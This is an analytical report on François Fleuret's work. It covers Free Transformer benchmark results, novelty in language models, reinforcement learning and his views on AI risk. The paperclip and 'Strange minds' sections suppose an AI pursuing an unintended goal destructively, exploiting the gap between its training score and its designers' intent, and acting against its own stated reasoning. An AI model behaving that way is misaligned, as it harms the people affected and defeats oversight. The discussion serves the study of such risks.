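With an allowance of 1/64 bit per token, the model behaved like a standard one. That allowance is only about one bit per line, while specifying one of the block's 57 possible positions takes 5.8 bits. With 1/8 bit per token, or about eight bits per line, Z determined the block's position. With one bit per token, Z also determined the noise. With eight bits per token, the encoder copied the whole line and the model generated faulty lines.

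### Gains and losses

Fleuret then trained ordinary language models from scratch, using 47 billion tokens for those with 1.5 billion parameters and 200 billion or one trillion tokens for those with 8 billion. The Free Transformers needed 3.6% more computation at the smaller size and 3.1% more at the larger. He kept the training settings that other researchers at FAIR had tuned for the standard models, which put the new design at a disadvantage.

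For the longest training run, he chose an allowance of half a bit because of the results at 200 billion tokens. Fleuret's talk adds results for one bit. These are the final scores of the models with 8 billion parameters, as percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Standard | Half a bit | One bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8 | 29.9 | 26.2 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
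| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.1 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| MMLU (many school and university subjects) | 59.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 70.7 | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 71.3 | 72.5 | 81.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 47.3 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 24.8 | 24.7 | 24.5 |

The half-bit model gained most on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Its scores on reading and factual recall mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. Fleuret emphasizes the improvements in programming and mathematics, which he says arguably require some form of reasoning.

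Some of the percentages in the paper make small changes look large. With an allowance of one bit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 56% on HumanEval+, but this means it solved 14 of the 164 problems instead of 9. In the table above, the standard model solved 44, the half-bit model 49, and the one-bit model 43, so the programming gain depends on the allowance.

Scores also fluctuated considerably during training. In the runs with 200 billion tokens, CommonsenseQA rose from 35.6% to 45.0% with half a bit but fell to 29.2% with a quarter of a bit. Fleuret therefore also reported averages over the last third of the longest run. By this measure, the half-bit model still gained 2.9 points on MMLU, 4.4 on CommonsenseQA and 2.5 on MBPP, but its apparent gain on BoolQ disappeared. The improvements on those first three benchmarks are thus more convincing than the one on HumanEval+.

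The extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain on MMLU. Training on five times as many tokens raised the standard model's score from 35.9% to 59.2%, and on that trend 3% more computation would add less than half a point.

It is harder to exclude the possibility that some of the benefit comes from reading the question better, without any hidden decision about the answer. When the Free Transformer answers a question, its encoder first reads the whole prompt to choose values of Z. The encoder's extra layer can look forward as well as back, which a standard model's layers can't do. Fleuret checked what Z contained only for the artificial lines, so we don't know what it represented in the models tested on the benchmarks.

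The paper makes a good case that drawing only words is an inefficient way to model texts that depend on an earlier hidden choice, but it doesn't identify any reasoning problem that a standard model cannot solve. Even the improved model got two thirds of the GSM8K problems wrong, and both versions answered without the training that reasoning models receive. Fleuret compares hidden decisions to a chain of thought outside the text. He expects combining the two to be promising, but he hasn't tested this. In the talk he also says it is unclear how well the method will work at very large scale.

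## 2026: new ideas, and what Fleuret says about risk

On 21 June 2026, Zhu Liang argued on X that a model trained to reduce its loss cannot have novel ideas. Fleuret replied that "the density they are learning is that of people who had new ideas". By "density" he means a probability distribution, which here gives the probability that someone would write any given text.

Liang's view is tempting because a low loss sounds like a reward for repeating existing texts. The mathematics behind Fleuret's reply is probably a standard identity. If people's texts follow a distribution p and the model's follow q, the average loss on a text x is

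E[−log q(x)] = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the texts, which measures how unpredictable people's writing is, and no model can reduce it. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that limits cheating in the Free Transformer. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities, q, equal the true ones, p. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every possible text the probability that people would write it, including texts that someone could have written but nobody has.

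Suppose researchers write short proposals to apply one of ten methods to one of ten problems, with all 100 combinations equally likely. Two models are trained on the same 50 proposals, all different. One memorizes them, giving them 99% of its probability in total and spreading the remaining 1% over the other 50 combinations. The other learns the pattern and gives each combination a probability of 1%.

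| Model | Loss on the training texts | Average loss on future proposals | Chance of writing an unseen combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes | 3.92 | 6.22 | 1% |
| Learns the pattern | 4.61 | 4.61 | 50% |

The entropy is 4.61, so the divergence is 1.61 for the model that memorizes and zero for the better model, half of whose output is new.

Liang is right that memorizing gives the lower loss on the training texts themselves. Fleuret's reply assumes that training produces a model that also predicts future texts well, which is reasonable for large language models. They are trained on most texts only once or a few times, so nearly every text is new when the model first predicts it. General rules also take less room than stored cases.

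A new combination of known methods and problems is a modest kind of new idea. An eleventh method would be a bigger one, and neither model in the example gives it any probability. Real language models give every sequence of words at least a tiny probability, but random typing could also produce any sequence. It matters more whether a good new idea is probable enough to turn up in a realistic number of attempts.

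### Rare ideas and reinforcement learning

The newer an idea is, the less training data there is about it. Suppose one text in a million contains a new idea, and a model gives such texts only a thousandth of the probability they should have. The model will then produce them a thousand times less often than people do, yet its average loss will be only about 0.000006 higher per text. Training does almost nothing to correct this error, because correcting it would hardly lower the loss.

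Published texts also tend to leave out how people got their ideas. A mathematics paper gives the proof without the months of failed attempts, so a model could learn how such papers read without learning how to find a proof. Imitating texts faithfully can even be a handicap. The many attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, all failed for more than 160 years, so a model that imitated them perfectly would usually have produced another failed proof.

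Fleuret has described a similar weakness. In late 2024 he told Monnet and Vos, in *Le règne de l'IA* ("The reign of AI"), that AI tools work well on cases like their training examples but can give extremely wrong answers on others. His examples were a self-driving car stuck behind a truck carrying traffic lights, and ChatGPT faced with a spoonerism, a kind of wordplay it had probably never trained on.

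When the interviewers suggested that generative AI invents nothing for now, Fleuret said this was true up to a point. He gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against successive versions of itself and independently reinvented all the human openings. This is good evidence that a trained program can find ideas without copying them, although people already knew these openings. But it doesn't support his 2026 argument about density, because AlphaZero had no human games to imitate and improved by trying moves and learning from the results.

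Language models now learn partly in this way too. Fleuret, in *The Path to AI*, a set of slides that cites work from 2025, describes the standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces them according to their relative quality. In the usual version, the weight of answer i depends on its score rᵢ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

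If one of eight answers is correct and scores 1, while the other seven score 0, the correct answer gets a weight of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Training then makes the correct answer more probable, even if people would rarely write it.

This changes the objective from writing what people would write to writing what scores well. Fleuret's reply therefore doesn't fully describe current models, which learn more than the density of human texts. But the change weakens Liang's argument at least as much, since these models do more than reduce their loss on existing texts.

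Imitation still matters because the model must first learn from human texts to produce good answers often enough for reinforcement learning to work. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, this will happen in all but about eight groups per million.

According to Fleuret's slides, Meta trained CWM, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, on about 13 trillion tokens of text and examples of code being run, then on 172 billion tokens of the model's own reasoning and actions, about 1.3% of the total. Token counts don't measure how much each stage changed the model's abilities. Fleuret thinks the field has probably passed the "data peak", and that synthetic data and self-play are probably the key to further progress. If he is right, the density of human texts will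 explain less and less of what models can do.

### Two forecasts from 2023

In the *Nota* interview, Fleuret said he saw enormous potential in connecting ChatGPT to programs that search the web, so that it could combine its own text with what they found and cite the source. He knew of no technical reason why this couldn't begin within months. He said he would be far less surprised if ChatGPT managed it within about two years than he was by what it could already do.

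The forecast was correct. By late 2024, Fleuret was telling Monnet and Vos that ChatGPT could look up information on the internet and write and run a small program to calculate something. But the forecast was fairly safe, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been searching the web and citing pages since February 2023.

He was more doubtful that ChatGPT could teach humanity things it doesn't know, as the computer Multivac does in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. He said this seemed "more complicated" and gave no date. In 2024 he called an AI that could invent a scientific theory one of the "grails" of research. He imagined giving a system all the scientific information from before 1915 and asking it for a theory, and said it would be incredible if it proposed something like Einstein's general relativity. The experiment would also be a good test of his later argument, because the system would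 learn from many people who had new ideas, but from no one who had already thought of general relativity.

*« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a mathematician had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. An AI had thus helped humanity learn something new within three and a half years of the interview. Fleuret was right that this would be "more complicated" than searching the web, but it was not a distant prospect.

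The proof is less decisive about where new ideas come from, because the mathematician and Claude worked together and it is unclear from the result alone which of them had the crucial idea. A clearer case is the famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May, a month before the exchange with Liang. After these results, it is hard to maintain that such models can't produce anything new. But the results don't show that learning the density of human texts would have been enough, because the leading models also learn by reinforcement.

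A proof is also different from a theory. Bernhard Riemann had stated the conjecture precisely, and mathematicians can check a proof step by step. Fleuret's imaginary system would have to work out for itself what was missing from the physics of its time.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. According to Imperatrice, Wang expects the coming year to be decisive and opposes handing society over to AI. Wang's former colleague Yann LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Fleuret also works at Meta, but no comment from him on the proof has turned up.

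### Jobs and artificial friends

The risks Fleuret himself has described mostly concern work and social life. In *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT*, he predicted that AI would, at a minimum, automate many white-collar jobs that had seemed safe from an industrial revolution. His list includes writing, editing, analysis, teaching support, psychological support, illustration and graphic design. He didn't estimate how many jobs AI would automate or how soon.

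He considered other effects much harder to foresee. He asked what will happen to written communication when everyone has a secretary that can turn a few points into a long, nuanced letter, and another that can summarize it for the recipient. He also asked what illusions and emotional ties will develop between people and chatbots.

By late 2024, Fleuret had an answer to the question about emotional ties. He told Monnet and Vos that virtual friends were likely to become spectacularly popular, because isolated people could create friends who were funny, subtle and touching. A Formula 1 fan, for example, could have companions who knew everything about the sport but didn't show it too much, to avoid humiliating him. Fleuret guaranteed that this would lead to a problem like Japan's *hikikomori*, people who withdraw from society, sometimes for years. He was surprised that it got so little attention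 in public debate.

This is the firmest prediction of harm in his surviving statements. He gives a plausible account of why people would be tempted, but cites no data on whether chatbots make users more isolated. A lonely person might also use a chatbot to practise talking to others.

The final slide of Fleuret's (2024) lecture *Intelligence Artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux* ("Artificial intelligence, between promises and challenges") adds some political concerns: legal liability, intellectual property, white-collar automation, declining trust in the media, imbalances between nations and giant companies, and an arms race. It also lists safety and interpretability, the study of how trained models work, among likely medium-term developments. The slide doesn't rank these problems or propose policies.

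### Paperclips and propaganda

*Nota* asked Fleuret why prominent people in AI were talking about a threat to humanity's survival. He replied that the new systems strongly recalled scenarios people had been discussing for about twenty years, in which programs gain autonomy and reach human-level intelligence. He mentioned Auto-GPT, a program released in March 2023 that could act through the internet and give itself new instructions to reach a goal.

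He then explained alignment, the problem of whether the goal someone gives a program matches what they want. His example was the paperclip maximizer, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, in which someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. A person would understand that this has reasonable limits, but a computer might take it literally and destroy the universe to make paperclips. The AI does harm only because it misunderstood the instruction, not out of ill will.

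Fleuret presents the risks of AI mostly as other people's fears. He told Nota that "there is this fear" of an autonomous AI with the wrong goal, but that "the fear is rather" that people will misuse AI for propaganda and disinformation. Someone might, for instance, order an AI to stop a political movement from being heard online. He also said that people don't really believe an AI will wake up one morning and decide to eliminate humanity. The French pronoun he used, *on*, can mean "people" or "we", so it is unclear whether he includes himself.

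The paperclip example fits reinforcement learning better than training that only imitates human texts. A model trained only to imitate would probably read "as many as possible" the way people mean it, with unstated limits. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, including behaviour that exploits a difference between the score and what the designers wanted. So the training that can take a model beyond what people have written can also give it a goal that nobody intended. Fleuret doesn't draw this connection in his surviving texts.

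He has also been cautious about whether AI has reached general intelligence. He told *Nota* that people had announced intelligence in the full sense at every major advance, and he half wondered whether experts were now entering a collective delusion. He left the question open but said that emergent properties were real. In *The Path to AI*, he calls language models extraordinary general-purpose "cognitive engines", but says that current designs lack fundamental abilities such as continuous and multi-modal reasoning.

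The sources found for this report don't include an estimate by Fleuret of the probability of human extinction, a date for artificial general intelligence, or a position on pausing or regulating AI development. Their absence isn't evidence that he thinks the danger is small. Fleuret has spoken about AI in Swiss broadcasts, including one in February 2025 on its global deployment and challenges, and he may have said more there than in writing.

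### Strange minds

The last page of *Strange Minds* has clearer implications for safety than anything else Fleuret has written, although the text doesn't mention danger. He writes that language models seem familiar, but that their origin, structure and relationship to reality are entirely different from ours. What we know about people, including how to infer what someone will do or think, "has no reason to apply to them". Fleuret advises readers who need a mental picture of a model to imagine a shapeless creature from another world.

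This matters for risk because people judge one another from small samples. If a colleague explains clearly why it would be absurd to turn the universe into paperclips, we can be fairly sure that the colleague wouldn't try it. A good explanation from a language model is weaker evidence of what it would do if given the task and the means. GPT-4 solved Fleuret's sugar table puzzle but not the one about fruit. If a model's abilities can be uneven in such an unfamiliar way, it might also reason well about a goal and then act against that reasoning.

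The 2024 lecture slides contain another example, in which an image recognition program correctly labels a photograph of a Weimaraner, a breed of dog, but answers "sundial" after someone alters the image to mislead it. A person who made this mistake would have something seriously wrong with their eyesight, but the program was otherwise good at recognizing dogs.

Still, "no reason" is too strong, and it conflicts with Fleuret's later reply to Liang. If models learn the distribution of texts that people write, knowledge about people should help predict much of what models write. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the resemblance between models and people varies. It should be closest on common subjects, where training data are plentiful. In unusual situations, very little in the data keeps a model close to human behaviour, and reinforcement learning can move it further away.

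Unusual situations are also the hardest to cover with safety tests. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That could still mean up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation gives no limit for situations unlike the tests, such as the truck full of traffic lights.
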